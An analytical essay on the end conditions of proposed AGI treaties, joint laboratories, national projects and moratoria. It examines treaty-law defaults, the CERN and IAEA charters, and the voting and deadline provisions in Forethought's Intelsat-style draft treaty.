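# How proposals for AGI projects and international AI agencies say they would end

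## What an end condition is, and which proposals are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than people at all of it. No treaty yet governs the development of either, but since 2023 researchers, campaigners and advisory bodies have drawn up many plans for treaties, joint laboratories, national crash programmes and outright bans. An end condition is a provision in such a plan for when the project, agency or treaty would close, loosen its restrictions or pass its powers to a successor. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that planners have given end conditions much less thought than the restrictions themselves.

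Definitions of AGI differ. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan from the Oxford research group Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that it do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The difference matters when a plan makes the arrival of AGI the trigger for its own winding-up, because a model could meet one definition but not the other.

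### Four families of proposal

A joint international AI laboratory is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory that governments founded in 1954. The London think tank Chatham House describes a coalition for AI research on that model as an increasingly prominent idea. The proposals differ a lot. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European research institute to develop trustworthy AI. It could close like any other institute. Forethought's project would build AGI and then superintelligence, and its members would ban all frontier training runs (the largest and most advanced) outside it, so ending the project would also mean giving up a monopoly.

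A national crash programme is modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme version, in which a government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control.

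An international agency would mostly leave the building of AI to others and check on them. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share its benefits, and would also set safeguards and monitor compliance, eventually with audits and inspections of data centres. States could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Alongside the agency, Belfield would have an allied megaproject carry out the biggest training runs. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against a joint laboratory and for a treaty with red lines now, followed by an IAEA-style verification body, on the premise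 that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

A moratorium is a ban on developing AI beyond a stated level, for a fixed or open-ended period. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would impose such a ban, possibly for decades. Other proposed bans have no end condition. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

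One plan can belong to several families. Many plans rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans that combine two or three such limits. Under Tolga Bilge's plan, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. (Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.) A plan like this includes both a laboratory and a ban, which need not end at the same time.

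### Why the end matters

Ending an ordinary research programme is a budget decision, but the proposed AGI projects and agencies would hold power that is harder to give up. Forethought wants its proposed project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, because a developer without close rivals can slow down, or stop for a few months, at dangerous moments. Forethought's note also lists concentration of power among its main worries about the scheme. Rendall and colleagues raise this worry about a national project, arguing that an American monopoly on superintelligence might protect the country from foreign dictators but still empower one at home.

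Moratoria need an end condition too, even though they build nothing, because someone has to monitor the world's chips for as long as the ban lasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, favours a global halt that would last "years, decades, or centuries" if need be. It also counts centralised control of computing as a major risk of authoritarian rule. A halt that lasted centuries would outlive the people who granted the emergency powers.

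An arrangement can also end too soon. If a moratorium collapses the year before researchers learn how to control superintelligent systems, it may have done little more than delay the danger. The institute's agenda therefore aims for a halt that could survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years after signing. Drafters have to guard against an arrangement ending too soon and against it lasting too long, and most provisions that make one less likely make the other more likely.

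### Ending, relaxing, withdrawing, handing over

People use "end" to mean four different things. Suppose twelve states sign a treaty that caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and creates an agency to inspect data centres and keep a register of advanced chips.

- The treaty ends if it lapses on 1 January 2036. The cap disappears, the inspectors go home, and all twelve states may train what they like. A clause that sets such a date, unless the parties renew, is a sunset clause.
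- The parties relax the treaty if they raise the cap to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP once developers meet a safety standard. The agency, the register and the inspections carry on. Finke calls the standard in this case a relaxation condition, and keeps the term termination condition for one that ends the agreement altogether. Raise the cap far enough, of course, and the difference vanishes.
- One state withdraws if it gives six months' notice and leaves. The other eleven must still obey the cap. If the leaver owns half the world's advanced chips, the treaty survives in law and does very little in practice.
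- The agency hands over if it closes and passes its inspectors and its register to a new United Nations body. Nobody becomes any freer. A joint laboratory might hand over in a quite different way, by giving each of its twelve members a copy of its best model, and then twelve governments would hold what one institution used to guard.

A plan can specify one of these in detail and omit the others. For instance, a treaty with a generous withdrawal clause and no termination clause can end only by states withdrawing one at a time.

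### Five questions for any text

1. What is the trigger? It may be a date, an event such as the arrival of AGI, or a finding by some body.
2. What evidence would show that the trigger has occurred? A date needs a calendar. "Broad scientific consensus" needs a poll, a panel or some other way of counting scientists, and a rule about which scientists count.
3. Who decides, and by what vote? A group of experts, a council of states and a single president would read the same evidence differently, and the voting rule fixes how many of them can block.
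4. What happens to the models, the computers and the powers? Trained models outlast the project that trained them, and so do data centres and the legal right to enter them.
5. What happens if no one agrees? Either the arrangement lapses or it continues. This is the default rule, and drafters often set it without noticing.

An invented clause might read, "The moratorium shall end when the Council, by a two-thirds majority, determines that reliable methods exist for controlling superintelligent systems." It looks complete because it has a condition, a decision-maker and a voting rule.

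Under the words "shall end when", the ban continues by default until the Council determines that the methods exist. Even if researchers solved the problem completely, the ban would stand until the Council met and voted. The clause sets no standard of evidence. Since the ban forbids anyone to build a superintelligent system, the evidence must come from weaker systems or from theory, and the members may well disagree about whether such evidence can ever be enough. It is also unclear whether the voting rule requires two thirds of all members or of those present. If the Council has twelve members and the rule means all of them, ending the ban takes eight votes and any five members can keep it going. The clause ends "the moratorium", but the treaty that created the Council might remain in force, so the fate of the inspectors and the chip register is open.

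Suppose the same Council, with the same majority rule, had this clause instead: "The moratorium shall end on 1 January 2032 unless the Council, by a two-thirds majority, extends it for two years." Five members can still block the other seven, but the veto now belongs to those who want the moratorium to end, even though the members' beliefs, the science and the voting threshold are the same.

### What treaty law supplies when a text is silent

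If a treaty doesn't say how it ends, international law supplies some default rules. The main source is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 42, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only as the treaty or the Convention allows, so a government cannot end or leave a treaty moratorium simply by announcing that it has served its purpose.

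Article 54 permits termination or withdrawal where the treaty's own provisions allow it. Otherwise it requires the "consent of all the parties", which they can give at any time after consulting the other contracting states. This is the ordinary way out of a ban with no end clause, and it means that one party out of 190 can block termination even if all the others agree to it.

Article 56 covers a single state that wants to leave a treaty with no provision on termination or withdrawal. The state may withdraw only if it is established that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies the right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. It is unclear whether either exception would apply to a ban on superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave would argue that arms-control treaties normally allow withdrawal, so this one must too. Its opponents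 would reply that the drafters knew those treaties and left the clause out on purpose. Article 56 also doesn't apply to a treaty that has a provision on termination, such as a moratorium "until scientists agree that it is safe". A drafter who adds an end condition but forgets a withdrawal clause may therefore make it harder for states to leave than one who includes neither.

Article 62 lets a party leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were "an essential basis" of their consent, and the effect is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state also may not invoke a change that its own breach caused. If researchers found a way to control superintelligent systems, the parties to a treaty written to wait for that discovery could hardly claim they had not foreseen it. The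 discovery also would not change their obligations. A state that had to stay under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still have to, though the reason for the limit would be gone. Finke's example is a state outside the treaty that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That is a better case, but it too would leave the members' obligations unchanged.

Another party's cheating probably gives states a stronger legal basis for ending or suspending a treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party materially breaches a multilateral treaty, the others can end it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend the treaty for itself, if it is the kind of treaty where one party's breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run far above a shared cap would seem to be such a breach.

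The Convention also covers the other kinds of ending. Loosening a cap requires amending the treaty, and under Article 40, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that refuses it. The old text still applies between that party and the rest, so a single party could hold all the others to the old cap. Article 59 treats a treaty as terminated if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and intend it to replace the first. If states disagree over whether any of these grounds exists, Article 65 requires the state that wants out to notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects and twelve months of talks do not settle the dispute, either side can request conciliators, whose report is not binding.

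None of this applies to a national crash programme, which needs no treaty. Its end depends on domestic law and on the government that runs it. For example, Congress can stop funding a project, and it can repeal a permanent ban on superintelligence by passing another statute.

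## Laboratories, agencies and national projects proposed without a stated end

The default rules of treaty law matter most when a treaty has no provision for ending, and most plans for joint AGI laboratories include none. Plans for national projects have the same gap, but treaty law doesn't cover them. Several of these plans provide for stopping a training run or research programme, but the institution itself would continue.

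### One lawful developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), one of the earliest of these plans, proposed the most powerful institution. A treaty would found a laboratory that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a compute threshold, for which the paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. To enforce the ban, members would keep a directory of advanced chips, order cloud companies to block larger runs, and refuse to export chips to states that had not signed the treaty or did not comply with it.

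Researchers at the laboratory would first try to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. If that worked, they would slowly build more capable systems, starting with narrow tools for science and medicine and moving on to general-purpose AI. The members would share the benefits. If the researchers could not prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

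This is a strict stopping rule for the laboratory's own work, but it does not affect the ban. If the researchers got stuck in the third year and waited fifteen years for a breakthrough, the ban, the chip directory and the export controls would all stay in place. The ban would also continue if the researchers succeeded, because Hausenloy and colleagues give the consortium no term, withdrawal clause, procedure for dissolving itself or successor.

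The paper expects the cap on computing to change, but only downwards. Training methods keep improving, so a model of a given ability needs less computing each year, and the consortium would lower the cap to keep the ban covering the same systems. Over decades, this would bring smaller and smaller computers under surveillance. The paper concedes that a cap may become unworkable as advanced models get cheaper to build, and in response it proposes a lower cap, more safety research and a monitoring agency.

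*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper proposing the same consortium, comes nearer to an end condition. Under its plan, innovation could go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. It is unclear which leaders and experts would decide, or how they would vote. It is also unclear whether their decision would lift the ban on outside developers or only allow the consortium to start on its next model, in which case the consortium's monopoly would continue.

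Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's scientists to sign non-compete clauses barring them from working on similar AI projects after they leave. If the consortium dissolved, the people who knew most about building dangerous systems would be bound by a promise to an employer that no longer existed. This suggests that they gave little thought to how the consortium would close.

Still, the proposal is a short position paper, not a draft treaty. It explicitly leaves aside political feasibility and the rules needed to enforce a ban, and it presents the consortium as one possible scenario. Miotti has since co-written a plan that does proceed in phases.

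### A European institute whose programmes expire

The Centre for Future Generations gave more thought to endings in its proposal for a European "CERN for AI", but only for the research programmes inside the institute. It borrows a practice from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives each programme director a lot of freedom for a fixed five to seven years. At the end, the institute would usually publish the programme's main results or license them to partners and spin-off companies. In rare cases, its own product team would sell them. Each programme therefore has a date that triggers its end and a plan for handing over its results, but the Centre proposes neither a trigger nor a handover for the institute itself.

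The Centre proposes some triggers for the institute as a whole, in what it calls a Responsible Governance Plan. An advisory board would draft the plan and the member states' representatives would approve it. The plan would settle in advance what the institute will change when AI crosses certain thresholds, so that its leaders don't have to redesign it under great pressure. The Centre's examples all add control: extra oversight when a model release becomes very risky, and wider security clearances, more vetting or more centralisation once the systems could do serious harm in the wrong hands. The plan could also include a trigger for winding the institute up, but the Centre doesn't suggest one.

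The cost of equipment might still force members to decide whether to keep the institute going. The Centre wants €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, and says AI chips last four years on average. Members would soon have to either replace most of the equipment or let it go out of date. But the Centre expects some future models to be too dangerous to publish or license. The institute would have to run these itself and sell access, which might bring in more than its programmes cost. Governments would then find it much harder to close the institute by cutting its budget.

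The Centre for Future Generations recommends making the European AI institute a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research. Its favourite example is EuroHPC, which runs European supercomputers. The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018 to last until 2026, but in 2021 it replaced the founding regulation with one that runs until the end of 2033. An institute of the same type would probably have an expiry date too, which the EU could extend just as easily.

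*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers", states that fear dependence on the two AI superpowers. Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of national manufacturers and became a single company in 2001. If an AI partnership did the same, it would end as a company that owned the models, with its former members as shareholders.

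### How CERN could close, and how the IAEA could

A proposal that uses CERN's name could also include a dissolution article like CERN's, which is Article XIV of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). None of the 23 articles in the Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in 1956, covers closing the agency.

| | CERN convention | IAEA Statute |
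|---|---|---|
| End of the organisation | Automatic if fewer than five member states remain; otherwise at any time by agreement between the members | No provision |
| A member leaves | After the convention's first seven years, with effect from the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice | After the Statute's first five years, or whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment |
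| A member breaks the rules | Two thirds of all members can end its membership | Two thirds of those voting can suspend its rights |
| Changing the text | Every member must accept | Two thirds of those voting approve and two thirds of all members accept; the change then binds everyone |
| What is left over | The host state liquidates; the remaining members share any surplus in proportion to all they have paid in, and cover any deficit | No provision |

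CERN's convention does not specify how many members must agree to dissolve the organization. Article XIV allows dissolution by "agreement between the Member States", which probably means all of them, because the convention names the Council and a majority where it calls for a vote, and Article XIV mentions neither. CERN can also close if its membership falls to four.

The IAEA may be easier to close than CERN, even though its Statute has no dissolution clause and the ordinary rule would therefore require every member to consent. Two thirds of the members could amend the Statute to add a dissolution article, which would bind the rest, whose only remedy would be to withdraw. CERN's members can't do this, since one refusal defeats any amendment to the convention. An organization whose founding treaty has no dissolution clause can still be closed if a majority can amend the treaty, so the amendment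 rule deserves as much attention as the missing clause.

The IAEA's founders were able to write a precise end condition, and did so for the Preparatory Commission that handled the early work. An annex to the Statute kept the commission in existence until the first General Conference had met and the Board of Governors had been chosen, and anyone could see whether those two things had happened. CERN's founders also began with a temporary body whose job had a visible end. This was a provisional council set up under a 1952 agreement, which they extended in 1953 while they wrote the permanent convention.

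CERN's dissolution clause, which divides assets among member states in proportion to what they paid, would be awkward for an AGI laboratory because a trained model can't be divided that way. Article II keeps CERN out of military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so its members would have money, land and machines to divide. If three states had paid 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an AI laboratory's costs and sold its data centres for €10 billion, they would receive €5 billion, €3 billion and €2 billion under CERN's formula. But the state that paid 30 per cent would get either a complete copy of the model or nothing. If all three got copies, a system that the laboratory was set up to keep in one place would have three separate owners.

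Under CERN's clause, the host state would also carry out the liquidation, so it would hold the models until that was finished. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting their laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore. If their proposal included this clause, Singapore as host would have to decide how to store or destroy the most capable AI in the world while the United States and China waited.

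The minimum of five members would not suit an AI consortium either. If the United States and China left a consortium of sixty states, the other 58 would still be far above the minimum, so the organisation and its ban would continue without binding the two most important developers. A threshold based on members' share of the world's advanced chips would make more sense, although someone would have to measure that share.

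### Agencies on the IAEA model

In the nuclear system, the inspection agency and the main treaty requiring inspections are separate. Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards to its own projects and wherever states ask it to. Most states accept inspections because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties had to decide 25 years after it took effect whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. If they had let it lapse, the IAEA would still have existed.

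*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that red lines should come before inspectors, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as a case where this order worked. But the IAEA's Statute is twelve years older than the treaty. The order matters for how an agency would end, because an inspectorate that exists only to enforce one treaty would have nothing to do once that treaty ended. The IAEA also promotes nuclear energy, so it has a reason to continue with or without any particular ban. Belfield's International AI Agency would have such a reason too, because it would work on research and benefit-sharing.

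In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) proposes an organisation under United Nations auspices that would enforce a global moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee deployment. He defines AGI as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

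His timetable runs for up to seven years and covers only the organisation's start-up. Governments negotiate and ratify the charter in the first two years. The organisation then builds its headquarters and tests its monitoring in pilot programmes. In the last phase, which begins in the fourth or fifth year, it enforces the moratorium in full. The charter he outlines ends with provisions for amendments and periodic reviews, which are meant to keep the organisation relevant in the long term. His glossary defines a moratorium as a "temporary prohibition", but the timetable includes no event that would lift it.

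The threshold makes the length of the ban more important. Christoph would require developers to report any training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, which works out as follows:

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

That is about 230 times less than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, on sale since 2022, could do that much computing in roughly a day. At that level an agency would be dealing with many ordinary companies within a few years, so a mandate with no end date would mean permanent supervision of much of the computing industry.

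### "Acquiring" AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). By AGI, the Commission meant AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and it wanted Congress to grant multiyear contracting powers to achieve this. Nothing in the recommendation would require the programme to do anything different once the United States had acquired AGI, although "acquiring" can look like an end condition.

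If the programme succeeded, it would own the most valuable and dangerous technology in the world, and governments generally acquire a military capability to keep it. The government would then want to stay ahead, and that goal has no end point. If AGI remained two years away for a decade, the goal would be a reason to keep spending. If China built AGI first, the United States would have lost the race but could still acquire AGI, and would probably hurry more. The recommendation also doesn't specify who would declare that a model had met the definition. Contractors would be tempted to announce success early, and officials who wanted the programme to continue could always find a task at which the model was worse than a person.

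Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known forecast of such a project in 2024, in a chapter called "The Project" of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and to go on from AGI to superintelligence. In his forecast, the project's hardest phase would begin at about the point when it achieved AGI, which is the Commission's goal.

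The Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a halt, but its agenda considers a national project as an alternative. The institute treats how such a project would end as a research question.

The closest thing to an official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It is a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, not to acquire AGI. Its deadlines cover the start of the work, including a first demonstration within 270 days, and after that the department reports to the president every year. The order has no expiry date, but this is less risky than in a treaty because any president may revoke it.

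Hastings-Woodhouse has thought hardest about how a national project should stop itself. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, and asks how to make such a project safer if it happens. Her three guiding priorities are to keep assessing how difficult it is to control systems more intelligent than people, to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to plan from the beginning for the "end-state", the world after AGI, because she thinks a plan to reach AGI first is not enough.

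Her main instrument is a series of checkpoints. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, at four kinds of moment:

- before a training run begins;
- after the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model receives new permissions, data or computing power.

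A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each step by a supermajority before the model could advance. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses are likely. Any member of the technical staff could also trigger a short halt, and the president could order one.

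These rules would pause the work without closing the project, which would keep its staff, data centres, models and legal powers, perhaps including control over everyone else's chip supply. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry towards defence needs, to effectively ban frontier training elsewhere, though lawyers dispute this. If a pause looked likely to last, she would have the United States tell China, show evidence of the danger if possible, and start work on a non-proliferation treaty. Political leaders, not the board, would make these decisions.

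Her end-state is a world in which the United States has used its advantage without violence, its adversaries keep their sovereignty and nobody retaliates. She admits that this may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. She does not say how the project would close or who would inherit its models. She considers ending it by force only if people inside the project stage a coup, and suggests planning emergency shutdowns or military intervention for that case.

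### What became of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project continued after reaching its goal on 16 July 1945, when it tested a bomb in New Mexico. Its first justification was its scientists' fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered that May. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the scientists later thought they had taken too many risks because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

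Officials began to plan for peacetime only in the project's last months. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up a civilian advisory group on atomic energy, which he called the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body. The committee helped prepare a bill, but many of the project's scientists campaigned against the version that reached Congress because they thought it left the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon wrote an alternative that favoured civilian control, and President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

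The new Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members, took over the laboratories, factories and nuclear material on 1 January 1947, almost seventeen months after Hiroshima. Until then the army had controlled them, and no law limited how long it could do so.

The government's nuclear monopoly survived the handover from the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear materials in government ownership and nuclear knowledge secret, and Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave the regulation of nuclear power to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, still designs nuclear weapons.

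The Manhattan Project had no written exit in 1942, and elected politicians wrote one later after an open argument, which is some reassurance about projects that begin without one. But they had time, because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949 and the American bombs did not help to design better ones while Congress deliberated. An AGI project might well use its models to speed up its own research, and seventeen months under temporary management could then be the decisive period.

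### The case for leaving the end open

The best argument for leaving the end open is that some purposes are permanent. CERN began in 1954 with no expiry date. A twenty-year term would have run out in 1974, three years after its members amended the convention to allow for a new laboratory with a far more powerful accelerator. They could do this because the convention lets them add new research programmes and retire old ones while the organisation continues. If the problem of AI safety returns with each generation of models, a laboratory working on it would need the same freedom.

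A closing date also changes how people behave before it arrives. Good researchers would hesitate to join a laboratory that might shut in six years. The effect would be worse for a sole lawful developer, because every member would know the first day it could legally race and would spend the last years of the arrangement quietly collecting chips and engineers.

It is also hard to write a sensible end condition so early. Hausenloy and colleagues chose a compute threshold in 2023 and warned that better algorithms could make it useless. An end condition written that year would probably have relied on similar measures. On this view, it is better to give the members a workable amendment rule, as the IAEA's founders did, and let them decide when they know more.

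Leaving the end unstated also makes an agreement easier to sign. Some governments think the world should never build superintelligence, and others want it soon. Both might join a laboratory for safe AI if they did not have to agree on when its monopoly would end.

I expect this last argument to appeal most to diplomats, but there is some evidence against it. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, concluded that the biggest obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses worries about feasibility and the incentives of companies and nations. A government asked to give up its own AI programme will surely want to know for how long. Leaving that out may help the drafters finish but then keep governments from signing.

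### When the institution is a monopoly

CERN and the IAEA do not need a fixed term because they have little that their members cannot do without. A state that leaves CERN keeps everything it has learned, since the results are public, and can build its own accelerator. A state that leaves the IAEA must still honour its existing project agreements, but it remains free to build reactors. Because members can punish a bad organisation by leaving, it stays tolerable even if nobody ever dissolves it.

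Members of the Multinational AGI Consortium would refuse chips to every state that had not signed its treaty, and presumably to any member that left. A state that left would lose its vote and its share of the benefits, and would still be unable to build advanced AI of its own. It is also doubtful that a state could leave at all under the Vienna Convention's rule for treaties without an exit clause.

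Amendment is a weaker safeguard here than at the IAEA. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no amendment rule, so the usual default would apply and no member would have to accept a change it disliked. Members would also be voting based on what the laboratory chose to tell them, because the proposal calls for strict secrecy, with research vetted before it goes even to scientists in the member states. This secrecy is sensible for security, but it would leave the people who run the laboratory best placed to judge whether its monopoly is still necessary.

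A national project without an end has the same problem with fewer participants. It would leave the monopoly with whoever was president at the time, which strengthens Rendall and colleagues' worry about a dictator at home. Congress could cut off funding, but this would only work while the project still needed the money. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger that a government project would concentrate power, but says it is beyond the scope of her study.

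The arguments for an open end are mostly arguments against fixing a date or a technical test too early. They don't justify leaving out who may call a vote on closing, what majority it needs, who guards the models in the meantime, or whether each member gets a copy. Drafters could settle these points today without predicting anything about AI. They could also set a deadline for negotiating the rest, as governments did in the 1960s with the interim agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat.

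## An interim treaty with a deadline for its successor

The governments that founded Intelsat in 1964 signed a temporary agreement that gave a committee a date by which to recommend a replacement. Forethought adapted this approach for AGI in its January 2026 plan, "Intelsat for AGI", which includes a plain-English draft treaty requiring members to settle permanent terms by a deadline.

### Nine founders, one project

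The founders would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan and China could both buy in later as ordinary members, as could companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

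The organisation would hire one or more AI companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. To stay well ahead of its rivals, it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The draft sets standards for "safe", "secure" and "beneficial" AGI, including that even a hostile state's hackers must be unable to steal the models. None of these standards affects when the interim period ends.

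The draft treaty is milder than the author's summary, which describes a total ban on frontier training outside the project. A member could train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, if the organisation approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The organisation could also change the threshold. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade.

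### Five years after AGI, or 2045

The draft describes the treaty as the basis of an interim arrangement. Members must make "definitive arrangements" at most five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner:

deadline = the earlier of (year of AGI + 5) and 2045

| AGI arrives in | Deadline | Time left after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
| 2038 | 2043 | 5 years |
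| 2040 | 2045 | 5 years |
| 2043 | 2045 | 2 years |
| 2050, or never | 2045 | None: members must settle the terms before AGI exists |

The AGI trigger therefore matters only if AGI arrives before 2040. After that the fixed date applies regardless, which keeps the members from arguing endlessly about whether AGI has arrived.

Such an argument is likely, because the treaty uses Forethought's demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must do essentially all useful work more cheaply than people. Read literally, this covers nursing and plumbing as well as law and programming. Forethought's earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), defined AGI by cognitive tasks alone, with no test of cost. The change could delay the deadline by years. Suppose that in 2031 the project's models outperform every scientist and engineer, but robots do not become cheap enough to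 replace plumbers until 2037. The deadline would be 2036 under the 2025 definition and 2042 under the treaty's. The project might have built superintelligence well before 2037, when the treaty's countdown would begin.

An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AI had crossed the line. The draft does not settle who appoints the experts, how they vote, or who decides that they are needed. Appointing them is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so a simple majority could presumably do it, and the United States would have one. If the United States expected the permanent terms to reduce its power, it would have a reason to prefer experts who are slow to declare that AI has crossed the line. Delaying the finding from 2031 to 2034 would give it three more years. But because the committee decides when the crossing happened, it could also find in 2034 that AGI had arrived in 2031,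 which would leave only two years to negotiate.

### The votes

Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and countries in good standing would hold 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Ordinary questions need a simple majority. The United States would have 52 per cent of the vote, so it could settle them alone, and nothing could pass against its wishes. Major decisions need two thirds. They include choosing the developer, limiting the values it may give the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amending the treaty. To pass one, the United States would need another 14⅔ points. The other founders have 15, so all nine voting together would exceed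 two thirds by a third of a point.

The non-voting shares make this arithmetic less certain, because the draft doesn't specify whether decisions need two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent. If all equity counts, the United States would still need 14⅔ points from other countries. If only voting equity counts, it would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could take every major decision by itself, as it could before anyone had bought the 23 per cent. It is also unclear whether non-members in good standing could vote with their 10 per cent, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If they could not, the United States would have at least two thirds of the voting equity unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale.

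The main text of the plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the members could not postpone or delete the deadline unless six founders agreed. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, and if only voting equity counted, the United States might be able to make either change alone.

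The draft treaty also omits two physical safeguards described in the main text. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and it would take six of them together to unlock the weights. Both safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, admits in its footnotes that the United States might not accept the switches. A weaker version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

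### The missing successor

The draft's provision for definitive arrangements is one sentence in the preamble, where treaties usually state purposes rather than obligations. The draft does not specify what the arrangements should contain, who would write them, or how members would adopt them. If members adopted them as an amendment, they would need a two-thirds majority, and the United States could veto any successor.

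The draft also has no rule for a missed deadline. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031 and the members have not agreed on a successor by the end of 2036. If the treaty lapsed, the training limit and the organisation that legally owned the models would end too, leaving the host countries with the data centres. If the treaty continued, the United States would keep its 52 per cent and have little reason to hurry. A dissatisfied ally could not easily leave, because the draft has no withdrawal clause.

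The plan is a rough draft, so it would be unfair to read it too strictly. Its author calls the details "almost certainly off-base" and says they are so concrete to make the plan easier to criticise. But the treaty that inspired the plan did settle most of these questions.

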